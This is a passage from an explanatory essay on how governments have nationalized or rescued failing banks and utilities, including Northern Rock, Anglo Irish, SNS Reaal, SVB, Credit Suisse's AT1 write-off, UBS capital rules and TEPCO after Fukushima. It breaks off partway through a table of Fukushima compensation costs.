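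Once creditors felt safe, the government could be strict with owners without setting off a run. It took over Gota Bank, whose parent company had gone bankrupt, and Gota's shareholders got nothing. A third large bank, Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken, asked for help but then raised new capital from its owners, who probably wanted to avoid similar terms.

Sweden treated Nordbanken's private shareholders more gently, buying them out at 21 kronor a share. The state already owned most of Nordbanken and had replaced its chief executive in 1991, so the buyout was hardly a seizure. The government moved the worst loans of Nordbanken and Gota into separate companies that could sell them slowly. It merged Gota into Nordbanken, which later became part of Nordea, and sold its last Nordea shares in 2013.

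### How to take over a bank in a few days

A government has to move quickly because a bank's customers can withdraw their money at any time. It usually guarantees deposits first, then passes a law that transfers the shares, and appoints a new board. It settles the value of the shares later, so that a dispute over the price can't delay the takeover.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had borrowed heavily from financial markets. In September 2007, news that it needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England started a run. Within days, customers withdrew £4.45 billion, a fifth of its retail deposits, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011). The Treasury guaranteed the deposits, and by the end of the year the Bank of England had lent Northern Rock about £27 billion. This support gave the government five months to look for a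 buyer, but every bidder wanted substantial state help to continue.

On Sunday, February 17, 2008, the British government announced that it would take over Northern Rock. Parliament passed a law that week, and on Friday the Treasury took all the bank's shares. The law applied to any British bank, but its main power lasted only a year.

Ireland moved at about the same speed with Anglo Irish Bank, a large property lender. The government announced its plan to take over the bank on a Thursday evening in January 2009, and trading in the shares stopped before markets opened the next day. Slattery reports in *What's next for Anglo Irish Bank shareholders?* that the lower house of parliament passed the law the following Tuesday. Iceland's parliament passed an emergency law in one day, October 6, 2008, and by October 9 the regulator had taken over the country's three largest banks.

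When SNS Reaal, a bank and insurer, ran into trouble over its property loans, the Netherlands already had a law that allowed the state to take it over. The central bank gave the company until 6 p.m. on January 31, 2013, to find a solution. The company found none that the authorities would accept, and the state took it over the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *State of the Netherlands nationalises SNS REAAL* (2013).

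President Truman lost the steel mills in 1952 because he had no legal power to seize them and Congress did not grant it. The British, Irish and Icelandic governments also lacked a suitable law at first, but they controlled their parliaments and could pass one in days. A missing law is therefore a smaller obstacle in a parliamentary system, at least during a panic.

### Who lost money and who lost their jobs

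| Bank | Shareholders | Creditors | Top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock (Britain), 2008 | Got nothing | Depositors and ordinary lenders protected | Chairman and chief executive had left in late 2007 |
| RBS (Britain), 2008 | Kept about 16% | Protected | Chairman and chief executive replaced |
| Glitnir, Landsbanki and Kaupthing (Iceland), 2008 | Lost everything | Domestic depositors protected; bondholders lost heavily | Replaced; several later went to prison |
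| Anglo Irish (Ireland), 2009 | Got nothing | Most protected; junior bondholders lost heavily | Chairman and chief executive had resigned a month earlier |
| Hypo Real Estate (Germany), 2009 | Last owners got €1.30 a share | Protected | Chief executive had left in October 2008 |
| SNS Reaal (Netherlands), 2013 | Got nothing | Junior creditors lost part of their money | Chief executive, finance chief and chairman left |

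The top managers left in every case, often before the state formally took over. The banks kept running without them because the branch staff and computer systems stayed. But losing the job was not always a severe penalty. Fred Goodwin left RBS with a pension of about £700,000 a year, which he agreed to roughly halve after a public outcry.

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), later renamed NatWest, was one of the largest banks in the world. The British government bought new shares in it instead of taking over the existing ones. It put in £45.5 billion over 2008 and 2009, and its stake peaked at 84.4%. By the time it sold its last shares on May 30, 2025, it had received about £35 billion, according to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*. Share sales brought in £24.8 billion, dividends £4.9 billion, and fees and similar payments £5.3 billion.

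The shortfall of about £10.5 billion on RBS understates the cost, because it excludes interest on money the state had invested for almost 17 years. The government says a collapse would have cost far more. That is a good reason for saving RBS, but it doesn't show that the state paid a fair price for the shares.

Anglo Irish shows how little a state may save by wiping out a bank's owners. A minister told Ireland's parliament that the bank's shares were trading at around €0.22 just before the takeover (Oireachtas, 2016). At that price the whole bank was worth less than €200 million, while the state eventually put in about €29 billion. Most of that money went to protect creditors, because Ireland had guaranteed most of its main banks' liabilities in September 2008, before it knew how large their losses were.

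Iceland couldn't have made such a promise, because its three banks had assets of around ten times the country's annual output. The government moved the banks' domestic deposits and most domestic loans into new banks, and left foreign bondholders with claims on the old ones. An emergency law also put depositors ahead of bondholders, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld this ranking in 2011. Even so, Laeven and Valencia put the gross cost of the crisis to the government at 37.6% of a year's output, the same as in Ireland.

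### What the shares were worth

Former shareholders in several countries sued, arguing that their banks had been worth something on the day of the takeover. A bank's value on that day depends on whether the valuer counts the help the state was already giving.

British law required the valuer of Northern Rock to assume that the state had withdrawn all its help and would give no more. He also had to assume that the bank was in administration, a form of insolvency, and could not carry on in business.

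A hypothetical bank has assets of £100 billion and debts of £96 billion, including £25 billion owed to the central bank. On paper, its shares are worth £4 billion. If it has to repay the central bank at once, it must sell assets quickly, perhaps at 85% of their stated value. To raise £25 billion, it has to sell assets it had valued at £29.4 billion. That leaves it with assets of £70.6 billion and debts of £71 billion, so its shares are worthless.

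The valuer assumed that Northern Rock had sold assets to repay its loans, and he set the compensation at nothing. More than 440 former shareholders challenged him. A hedge fund, Harbinger, argued that he could instead have subtracted the loans from the bank's assets at their stated value. In the invented example, that would leave £75 billion of assets and £71 billion of debts, so the shares would still be worth £4 billion. The Upper Tribunal ruled for the valuer in 2011, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2013.

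The European Court of Human Rights also rejected the shareholders' claim, as reported in City AM's *Northern Rock shareholders lose legal fight*. The court accepted that the state could keep the value its support had created, partly to discourage other banks from relying on rescues.

The state later got all its money back from Northern Rock and another mortgage bank, Bradford & Bingley, according to UKGI's *Return of Bradford & Bingley and NRAM Limited to private ownership*. Recovering the money took until 2021, and no private lender had been willing to wait that long on acceptable terms, so the recovery is weaker evidence that the bank had been sound than many shareholders would think. The shareholders have a better complaint about the law. Parliament largely decided the result when it chose the assumptions, since few banks would be worth anything if they had to repay a quarter of their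 debts overnight.

In Ireland, the assessor also had to ignore any future state help beyond the existing guarantee of Anglo Irish Bank's debts. He too set the shareholders' compensation at nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Former Anglo Irish shareholders due no compensation*.

Germany was more generous to the owners of Hypo Real Estate, a property lender with €102 billion of credit lines and guarantees from the government and other banks. The government first offered to buy their shares at a price valuing the company at about €290 million, but the American investor Christopher Flowers did not want to sell, DW reported. Parliament passed a law that allowed expropriation, but the government never used it. In June 2009 shareholders approved new shares that gave the state's rescue fund, SoFFin, 90% of the company (SoFFin 2009). Under German company law, as amended for the crisis, the fund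 could then force the remaining owners to sell.

The German owners received €1.30 a share. In 2013 a Munich court found this fair because it matched the three-month average market price, according to DW's *Court deals blow to investors* (2013). But investors were paying that price for a bank that only state support kept in business, and the British valuer would have had to disregard that support. The German owners got more because of the valuation rule, not because their bank was healthier.

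When Germany took over the whole of Hypo Real Estate, it also took on the lawsuits against the bank. Investors claimed that the bank had hidden its exposure to risky American securities. A higher Munich court sided with them, but The Irish Times' *Germany may face €500m Hypo Real Estate compensation bill* reported that the bank expected to win on appeal.

The Dutch government tried to make junior creditors bear losses as well, by expropriating them along with the shareholders of SNS Reaal. It expected to save €1 billion. Junior creditors accept being repaid after a failed bank's other creditors in return for higher interest. The Dutch courts valued the shares at zero but awarded the junior creditors about €805 million plus interest, and the Supreme Court upheld this in April 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Ministry of Finance to pay compensation to holders of expropriated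 SNS securities* (2023).

The Dutch investors' association VEB estimated that the creditors recovered roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their investment, before interest. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Nationalisatie SNS REAAL* (2024), the finance minister conceded that the private sector had borne much less of the cost than the government had intended. The British, Irish and Dutch decisions all allowed a state to pay shareholders nothing, so creditors' claims proved the greater legal risk.

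### How often banking crises lead to nationalization

Laeven and Valencia count 164 banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. They describe government policy in 81 of them and record significant nationalizations in 42 of those, just over half. They call a nationalization significant if the state took over banks important to the whole financial system or bought a majority of their shares. The proportion was similar in the crises that began in 2007 and 2008, at 13 out of 24.

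Rich and poor countries used broadly the same policies, but rich ones more often guaranteed banks' debts. The median cost to the government was 6.7% of a year's output in rich countries and 7.5% in the rest. These are gross costs, which count all the money put into a bank such as RBS even if the state later gets most of it back. Over four years, the economies of rich countries fell behind their earlier trend by a median of about 32% of a year's output, compared with 11% elsewhere, though the banks did not necessarily cause all of that loss.

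The way a crisis gets into the database probably makes nationalization look more common than it is. Very large losses are enough on their own. Otherwise, the banks must be in serious distress and the government must have used at least three of these six measures:

- freezing deposits or temporarily closing banks
- nationalizing important banks
- spending at least 3% of output on restructuring banks
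- lending banks unusually large amounts of cash
- guaranteeing banks' debts
- buying assets worth at least 5% of output

Suppose two countries have equally bad crises, and both guarantee their banks' debts and lend them a lot of cash. One then nationalizes its largest bank, while the other persuades a healthy rival to buy its own. Only the first country enters the database, because only it has used three measures. Credit Suisse made up 14% of Swiss banking when it failed in 2023, but its sale to UBS does not count as a systemic crisis, partly because the state spent nothing on restructuring. The cost figures have a similar bias, since high spending can itself qualify a crisis for inclusion.

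For recent years, the two economists searched International Monetary Fund reports for about 250 words and phrases, then checked the possible crises by hand. The search terms include "bank nationalization" and "government rescue", so the search is also more likely to miss a quiet private solution.

Other choices lower the count. For example, the table lists no significant nationalization in Spain's crisis, although the Spanish state took control of Bankia, one of the country's largest lenders, in 2012. The database counts countries rather than banks, so it can't show what share of failing banks a government took over or what happened to their owners. It does support the conclusion that nationalization is a common response to a severe banking crisis.

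### Why governments got different terms

In October 2008 the British government wanted all the large banks to take new capital, but HSBC refused. In Culpepper and Reinke's account, HSBC was the British bank whose foreign income gave it an "outside option." The large American banks depended on their home market and accepted the US government's investment.

The American government invested in strong banks as well as weak ones, so taxpayers shared in the recovery of both. The British government ended up with only the banks that needed its help, mainly RBS and Lloyds.

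Foreign business doesn't protect a bank that has run out of money. RBS operated in more than 50 countries, and Iceland's banks had grown mostly by borrowing and lending abroad, but their owners still lost control or everything. This fits Culpepper and Reinke's argument, which is about healthy banks. Barclays fits less well, because it had a large British business but still avoided state capital by raising about £7 billion, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. A bank's ability to raise money abroad may therefore matter as much as its foreign earnings.

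The American side of the comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the government's terms were so generous that most of the banks had good reason to accept them even without pressure. JPMorgan is better evidence of pressure, because it took the money even though its share price suffered when the plan became public.

Woll looks instead at whether a country's banks organized a rescue together. She compares the banks and the government to two drivers in a game of chicken, who speed towards each other until one swerves and loses. If the banks do nothing, the government has to pay for the rescue.

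In Denmark, all the banks agreed to pay into a shared rescue fund, and the state promised to cover any losses the fund could not. The large French banks met daily, designed a joint borrowing scheme and accepted state capital together. German banks, which were split into three groups with separate associations and little loyalty to each other, reluctantly agreed to a national plan. The head of Deutsche Bank then said he would be ashamed to take public money. The Irish government considered having two other banks lend to Anglo Irish but dropped the idea.

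| Country | Did the banks act together? | Effect of rescues on the budget, as of 2011 (Woll) | Bad loans at their peak, share of all loans (Laeven and Valencia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | +€2.4 billion | 4.5% |
| Germany | Tried, then gave up | −€16.6 billion | 3.7% |
| Denmark | Yes | +€0.7 billion | 6.0% |
| Ireland | No | −€35.7 billion | 25.7% |

Denmark and Ireland are hard to compare because Irish banks had about four times as large a share of bad loans (last column). Rescuing the Irish banks would have been far more expensive however well they cooperated. They may also have failed to help each other because none of them had money to spare. The comparison between France and Germany is more convincing because their banks had similar levels of bad loans, though these figures leave out German banks' losses on American mortgage securities.

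The owners of failed banks gained little when banks did not act together. Anglo Irish's shareholders got nothing, although Irish banks had cooperated as little as any in the study. The benefit went to creditors and to the owners of stronger banks, such as Deutsche Bank, who avoided paying to rescue their rivals.

A government can still charge those owners later. The other Dutch banks hadn't organized a rescue of SNS Reaal, but after the takeover the government imposed a one-off levy of €1 billion on the country's banks, in proportion to their insured deposits. The levy was more than a quarter of the €3.7 billion the government expected the rescue to cost.

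### Taking over a healthy bank

Nearly all the banks that governments took over between 2008 and 2013 had failed or could not survive without state money, so these cases don't show whether a government could take over a profitable firm whose owners can refuse, which would be harder.

In rare cases, governments have taken over healthy banks. India nationalized 14 large private banks in 1969, and France nationalized 39 banks in 1982, soon after the Socialists won power. Both governments wanted more control over who got credit, and neither faced a banking collapse. India's Supreme Court struck down the first law, partly because of how it set compensation, and France's Constitutional Council rejected the first French compensation formula. Both governments then took the banks under new laws that paid the owners more.

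## 2010–2026: rules for closing large banks, and their test in 2023

A state that nationalizes a failing bank removes the owners but takes on the losses, as Ireland did with Anglo Irish. After 2008, lawmakers in many countries tried to write rules that would let customers keep using a large bank after it failed, while its shareholders and bondholders took the losses.

### How the rules are supposed to work

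In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 filled the gap that Bernanke had complained about. It lets the FDIC take over a large failing financial company that is not an ordinary bank, if the Treasury secretary and the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agree. The FDIC must then remove the managers responsible, and shareholders are paid last. Large banks must also write "living wills", which are plans for how they could fail in an orderly way.

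The European Union passed a similar law in 2014. Since 2016 the law has generally required shareholders and creditors to absorb losses of at least 8% of a failing bank's liabilities before a fund financed by other banks can help.

The Financial Stability Board has published a yearly list of the world's most systemically important banks since November 2011, when it named 29. A bank on the list needs more equity than other banks, starting at an extra 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. It also needs bonds that an authority can cancel or convert into equity. Since 2022, the standard has required equity and these bonds together to equal at least 18% of risk-weighted assets. The bank's parent company often issues the bonds, so that the authority can impose losses on the parent's creditors while the bank itself stays open.

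Suppose a bank has assets of 100, and bad loans then reduce them to 90.

| | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Shares | 8 | −2 | 7 |

The old shares absorb the first 8 of the loss, and the authority cancels them. The bonds absorb the other 2, leaving bonds of 10, and the authority converts 7 of those into new shares. The bondholders now own the bank through shares worth 7 and still hold bonds of 3, so they have lost 2. Depositors lose nothing, and the state spends no money.

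If the authority had stopped after cutting the bonds to 10, the bank would have been solvent but had no equity. Few people would leave money in a bank that the next bad loan could make insolvent. Converting the 7 to equity brings equity back almost to its original level.

The asset value of 90 is the hardest number in the table to get right, because the authority usually has only a weekend to estimate it. If the assets turn out to be worth 85, the new shares are worth 2 instead of 7. A bail-in also brings in no cash. If depositors ask for 30 on Monday, the bank has to borrow it, probably from the central bank, even if its balance sheet looks sound. The bondholders who take the losses may also be other banks or pension funds.

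### Whether investors believed it

If investors no longer expect a rescue, large banks should lose the cheap borrowing that the expectation gave them. Economists have to estimate the interest rate a bank would pay if there were no rescues, because nobody can observe it.

One way to measure the subsidy large banks get from an expected government rescue is to compare their bonds with those of small banks, after allowing for differences in risk. GAO did this in 2014 with 42 versions of a statistical model. In all 42, large American banks borrowed more cheaply than small ones in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half the versions showed the large banks paying more. But most also predicted that the advantage would return if credit risk rose to crisis levels, as one would expect if the guarantee matters only in a crisis. The International Monetary Fund's April 2014 *Global Financial Stability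 Report* still found a subsidy to the most important banks in 2011–12, though its estimates were imprecise, at $15–70 billion a year in the United States and $90–300 billion a year in the euro area.

In its 2021 evaluation of the reforms, the Financial Stability Board looked at bond prices, credit ratings and the cost of insuring bank debt. It found that the funding advantage had shrunk since the reforms but not disappeared. The listed banks' capital ratios had roughly doubled since 2011, so their borrowing costs had changed partly because the banks were safer. The board also complained that authorities often didn't know who held the bail-in bonds.

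In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu used share prices and accounts to estimate how far each large American bank was from insolvency, then compared its borrowing costs before and after the 2008 crisis at the same distance. The extra interest that banks paid over a safe borrower's rate was 50–100% higher after the crisis, so a bank that once paid 1 percentage point extra would now pay 1.5 to 2 points for the same risk. The economists conclude that creditors now think a bailout is much less likely. Investors may also have learned in 2008 that banks are riskier than they look, which would raise borrowing costs too, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

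### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, served technology start-ups. Its deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year the bank had a loss of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep, against equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave that loss out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds.

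About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion by the following morning. Together that was about four-fifths of the bank's deposits, and the run was far faster than the one on Continental Illinois.

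Regulators closed SVB on Friday, March 10. The FDIC at first told uninsured depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and the rest as it sold the bank's assets. By Sunday evening the government had instead decided to protect all depositors at SVB and at Signature, a New York bank that had lost a fifth of its deposits within hours that Friday. It used the 1991 law's exception for threats to the whole financial system.

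SVB's shareholders got nothing, and its top managers lost their jobs. The parent company went bankrupt, and holders of about $3.3 billion of its bonds had to seek repayment through the bankruptcy. The FDIC refused to return about $1.9 billion that the parent had kept at the bank. The staff kept working in a bridge bank, a device Congress had created after Continental. Two weeks later, First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought most of the business.

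Officials defended the protection of depositors by arguing that thousands of companies might otherwise have missed their payrolls and that customers of other regional banks might have run on Monday. Critics pointed out that the ten largest accounts at SVB held $13.3 billion in total, and argued that their owners could have looked after themselves. The loss to depositors would also have been modest. The FDIC first estimated its cost for SVB at $20 billion, which is about 11 cents per dollar of the $175 billion in deposits the bank had before the first day of the run, or 15 cents per dollar of the $133 billion it had afterward. But nobody knew the figure that weekend, and even the fear of losing 15 cents on the dollar would have given depositors at other banks good reason to move their money first.

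In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks had cost $16.3 billion, and charged this to banks with more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits. It expected 114 banks to pay, so most American banks paid nothing. In January 2025 the agency filed a civil suit against 17 former SVB executives and directors, alleging mismanagement that included letting the bank pay its parent a $294 million dividend a few months before the bank failed.

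The Federal Reserve helped the owners of other banks less visibly, by offering those banks one-year loans against government-backed bonds at full face value, even if the market price was much lower. This lending peaked at about $168 billion in early 2024. Like the rate cut in Farhi and Tirole's model, it required nothing from shareholders.

SVB was a poor test of bail-in. It was not on the international list, and in 2018 Congress had exempted banks of its size from many of the strictest rules. Its parent company's $3.3 billion of bonds could not have covered a $20 billion loss. The case did show that regulators will protect uninsured depositors even at a bank little known outside California. Depositors elsewhere still preferred the largest banks. In the week SVB failed, small American banks lost about $119 billion of deposits while the 25 largest gained about $67 billion. Some of the depositors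 who moved to big banks were probably counting on a rescue, though those banks also faced stricter rules and held more capital.

### Why Switzerland set its plan aside

Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, was on the list and met the requirements. At the end of 2022 its equity and loss-absorbing bonds together came to nearly a fifth of its assets, much like the bank in the example. But after years of scandals and losses, customers no longer trusted it, and they withdrew CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last three months of that year. On March 15, 2023, five days after SVB closed, the chairman of its largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, ruled out putting in more money. The next day Credit Suisse said it would borrow up to CHF 50 billion from the Swiss central bank, but the run continued.

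FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse ready that weekend. It would have cancelled the bank's shares and converted more than CHF 50 billion of its bonds into new shares. The government instead arranged a sale to UBS, the country's largest bank, and announced it on Sunday, March 19.

The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Nobody had ever bailed in a bank on the list, and the week after SVB's collapse was a bad time for a first attempt. American investors held many of the bonds, and swapping them for shares raised questions under American securities law that the authorities had not fully settled. Credit Suisse also lacked trust more than capital, so customers might have kept leaving even if it had twice as much equity.

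Switzerland also had no standing law for providing the public cash that either a resolution or the sale would need, so it had to create one by emergency ordinance in the same week. The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in further loans, half of them guaranteed by the government, and Credit Suisse's borrowing peaked at CHF 168 billion. The government also promised UBS up to CHF 9 billion if losses on certain assets exceeded CHF 5 billion. UBS gave up both guarantees in August 2023. By then taxpayers had paid nothing and the state had collected about CHF 200 million in fees, though, as with the American rescues, the cash result understates the cost.

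Critics read the episode as a failure of the whole project and another case of time inconsistency. They argue that if a government won't use the plan for a bank that met the rules, in a country that had spent a decade preparing, investors have little reason to believe it will use one next time. The Financial Stability Board disagreed in its October 2023 review of the year's bank failures. It concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative for Credit Suisse and that the framework was sound, but that access to cash and cross-border legal problems needed fixing. The board designed the framework, so it has an interest in defending it, but Swiss officials' preference for another option does not show that resolution would have failed.

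### The shareholders' 3 billion and the bondholders' 16.5 billion

Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion, or CHF 0.76 per share, compared with a market price of CHF 1.86 on the Friday before the sale. The government changed the law so that shareholders had no vote on the sale. On the day the sale was announced, FINMA also ordered the bank to cancel all of its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. These bonds pay high interest because investors can lose everything while the bank is still operating.

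In the worked example, bondholders lose nothing until the shares are worthless. Credit Suisse's AT1 bond contracts, however, allowed the bonds to be written off completely after a "viability event" without requiring shareholders to be wiped out first. FINMA argued that the state's extraordinary support was such an event. European Union regulators said the next morning that shareholders would still lose first in the EU.

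Some of the losses fell on ordinary savers. The pension fund of the Swiss retailer Migros lost CHF 100 million and led the legal challenge, according to IPE. UBS benefited because the bank it bought no longer owed the 16.5 billion. It later recorded a gain of about $29 billion because it had paid far less than the bank's accounting value, but it also took on a great deal of risk and years of restructuring costs.

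On October 1, 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's write-off order. About 3,000 investors had appealed in some 360 cases, and the court took one as a test, according to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025). The judges found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. The state had supplied cash, which did not directly increase the bank's capital. The judges also found that taking property on this scale needs a clear legal basis, and that existing banking law was too vague to provide one. The government had added a specific write-off power to its emergency ordinance on the day of the rescue, but the court held that this clause was unconstitutional.

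The court has not decided whether to reverse the write-off, and it is unclear who would pay if it did. UBS expects no liability and has set aside no money, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025). Graham, Revill and Knolle reported that UBS shares fell more than 3.5% on the afternoon of the announcement. The bank was then worth roughly CHF 100 billion, so if the ruling explains the whole fall, investors expected it to cost UBS about CHF 3.5 billion, or a fifth of the value of the cancelled bonds. This estimate is crude because it relies on one afternoon's trading.

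FINMA (2025) defended the write-off as part of an overall package to stabilize the bank, and it and UBS took the case to the Federal Supreme Court. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026. Three other decisions that year went the authorities' way:

- In July an American appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and not as a market participant, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026).
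- The Federal Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and dismissed a claim for damages against the state, as Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, explain.
- In October the same court ruled that the government had lawfully cut or cancelled the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026).

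The bonus ruling is the most interesting for the bondholders, because it overturned a decision by the same court that had sided with them. That court had held that the government could suspend the bonuses during the rescue but not cancel them. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court found this reading of the law too narrow. The ruling probably improves FINMA's chances in the bond case. But a bonus at a bank that needed saving is a weaker claim than a bond, and the bond case also depends on the wording of a contract.

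Swiss rules published in October 2025 will rank AT1 bondholders ahead of shareholders, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025). That would rule out a repeat of the 2023 result, and it suggests that officials were uncomfortable with that result, whatever they argued in court.

### What two failures can establish

In March 2023, SVB's shareholders lost everything, and Credit Suisse's shareholders lost about 60% of what remained of their investment over one weekend. Payments, lending and most jobs survived the first few weeks. The governments therefore did not save these banks for their shareholders' benefit, though Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion, more than anyone would have expected from the Swiss rules.

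The cases provide much less evidence about bail-in, because neither government tried it on a large scale. SVB had too few bonds to convert, while Credit Suisse had plenty, but the Swiss government left more than CHF 50 billion of them untouched. The holders of those bonds did best of all, because they had been paid extra interest for the risk of a bail-in and the state then spared them the loss.

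A better precedent is Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with about €147 billion of assets. In June 2017 the European authorities cancelled its shares, used its junior bonds to absorb losses and sold the bank to Santander for one euro, all overnight. Its branches opened as usual. The same law covered two failing banks near Venice, but that month Italy spent about €4.8 billion, and offered guarantees of up to €12 billion, so that another bank could take them over without losses to their ordinary bondholders.

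Popular, SVB and Credit Suisse all had a healthy bank ready to buy them. The rules exist for cases where authorities bail in a bank on the international list and it must then win back its customers without a buyer, which no authority has yet attempted.

### UBS after the merger

Switzerland is now much closer to that situation. Its largest bank, UBS, has absorbed the second-largest and has assets of nearly twice the country's yearly output. If UBS fails, no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy it.

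The Swiss government wants UBS to have more equity behind its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose the Swiss parent owns a foreign business valued at 50, financed with 30 of equity (60%, roughly what the old rules required) and 20 of debt. If the business falls in value to 10, the loss of 40 uses up that equity and another 10 of the capital that supports Swiss lending. With 90% backing, the equity would be 45, which would cover the whole loss and leave the capital for Swiss lending intact. It would also be easier to sell the foreign business cheaply in a crisis, because the sale would no longer damage the parent's capital.

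Keller-Sutter was still insisting on full capital backing for foreign subsidiaries in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *UBS* (2026). In September the upper house of parliament rejected that by 23 votes to 22 and then chose 90% by 29 to 16, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). On November 24 a committee of the lower house backed the same figure by 13 to 12, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026). The full lower house was due to vote in December. If a law passes, 50,000 voters can demand a referendum, and the Social Democrats have hinted that they will seek one if parliament softens the rules.

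UBS estimates that the 90% rule would require another $16 billion of equity, and puts the total increase since it bought Credit Suisse at $33 billion. It calls the tightening excessive. Shortly before the September vote, its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said it would be "bearable" to meet some of the requirement with AT1 bonds, according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026). Credit Suisse's investors are fighting in court over the same kind of bonds, which makes parliament's preference for equity understandable.

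Artisan Partners, an American investor in UBS, claims that the rules could cost shareholders $36 billion in market value, and has urged the bank to leave Switzerland. Shareholders would still own the extra equity, so a loss larger than the $33 billion increase must include something else, such as business lost to foreign rivals. UBS itself estimates that all the requirements that followed from the acquisition would cost it $2.5 billion a year.

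Colliander reports that in September UBS discussed moving its headquarters, perhaps by merging with a foreign bank. This threat, the same "outside option" that HSBC had in 2008, may have helped reduce the requirement from 100% to 90%. But UBS did not get the weaker version it wanted, and by mid-November Reuters was reporting that the bank was close to dropping its opposition. The threat is also less frightening than it would be from a power company, because if UBS left, Switzerland would lose jobs and taxes but another government would have to worry about rescuing the bank.

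## 2011–2026: TEPCO and PG&amp;E after their disasters

An electricity company is harder to replace than most banks, because a failed bank's customers can usually move their money to another bank, while a household can't switch to another set of power lines. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) supplied about a third of Japan's electricity, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) serves 16 million people in California. Each caused a catastrophe that cost more than all its shares had been worth. Both companies kept operating, and their shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares.

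### Fukushima and the bankruptcy Japan avoided

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant and knocked out its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and around 160,000 people left their homes.

Under a Japanese law of 1961, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for all the damage from an accident, even if it was not at fault. The law makes an exception for extraordinary natural disasters, but the government refused to apply that exception to TEPCO. TEPCO's accident cover was only ¥120 billion.

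Japan already had a procedure for companies that couldn't pay their debts, and had used it a year earlier for Japan Airlines. A court supervised the airline's reorganization while its planes kept flying. The shares became worthless, lenders forgave most of their loans, and a state-backed fund sold the recovered airline on the stock market in 2012. Existing law therefore allowed an important service to continue even if its owners lost their investment.

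TEPCO's bonds made bankruptcy less attractive. The company had issued about ¥5 trillion of them, and the law ranked holders of power companies' bonds ahead of other creditors, including accident victims. Suppose a power company's business is worth 10, and it owes 5 to bondholders, 4 to banks and 6 to victims. In bankruptcy, the bondholders would be paid in full, leaving 5 to cover the 10 owed to banks and victims.

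| | Owed | Paid in a bankruptcy | Paid if the state advances the victims' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Banks | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Victims | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Shareholders | – | 0 | Keep their shares |

After the bondholders take their 5, the remaining 5 has to cover debts of 10, so the banks and the victims get half of what they are owed. But the state could pay the victims the missing 3 and still let the shares become worthless. The victims' low rank was a good reason to spend public money, but not to spare the shareholders or the banks.

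Officials had other worries. Nobody knew in 2011 how large the claims would become. If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, fuel suppliers might have demanded cash and contractors might have left the damaged reactors. The company's bonds were also a large part of the Japanese corporate bond market. Banks had lent TEPCO about ¥2 trillion in the weeks after the accident, and they refused when Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, suggested that they forgive some of their older loans.

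The state was also protecting itself. It had promoted nuclear power for decades and licensed the plant, so if TEPCO had gone bankrupt, the disaster's victims would have turned to the government for compensation. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe evacuees damages, but officials could not have counted on that in 2011.

### How the compensation fund works

In September 2011 the government created a public body to finance the compensation. The government gives this body special bonds, and the body cashes them when TEPCO needs money for victims. Japan's nuclear power companies, including TEPCO, pay the body a yearly levy, which it passes to the treasury. TEPCO also pays an extra levy that depends on its finances.

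This is in effect an interest-free loan that TEPCO and its competitors repay over decades. TEPCO's accounts treat the money as income rather than debt, which keeps the company solvent on paper.

The government's estimate of the total cost has more than doubled since 2013.

| Cost (¥ trillion) | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.2 | Power companies and their customers |
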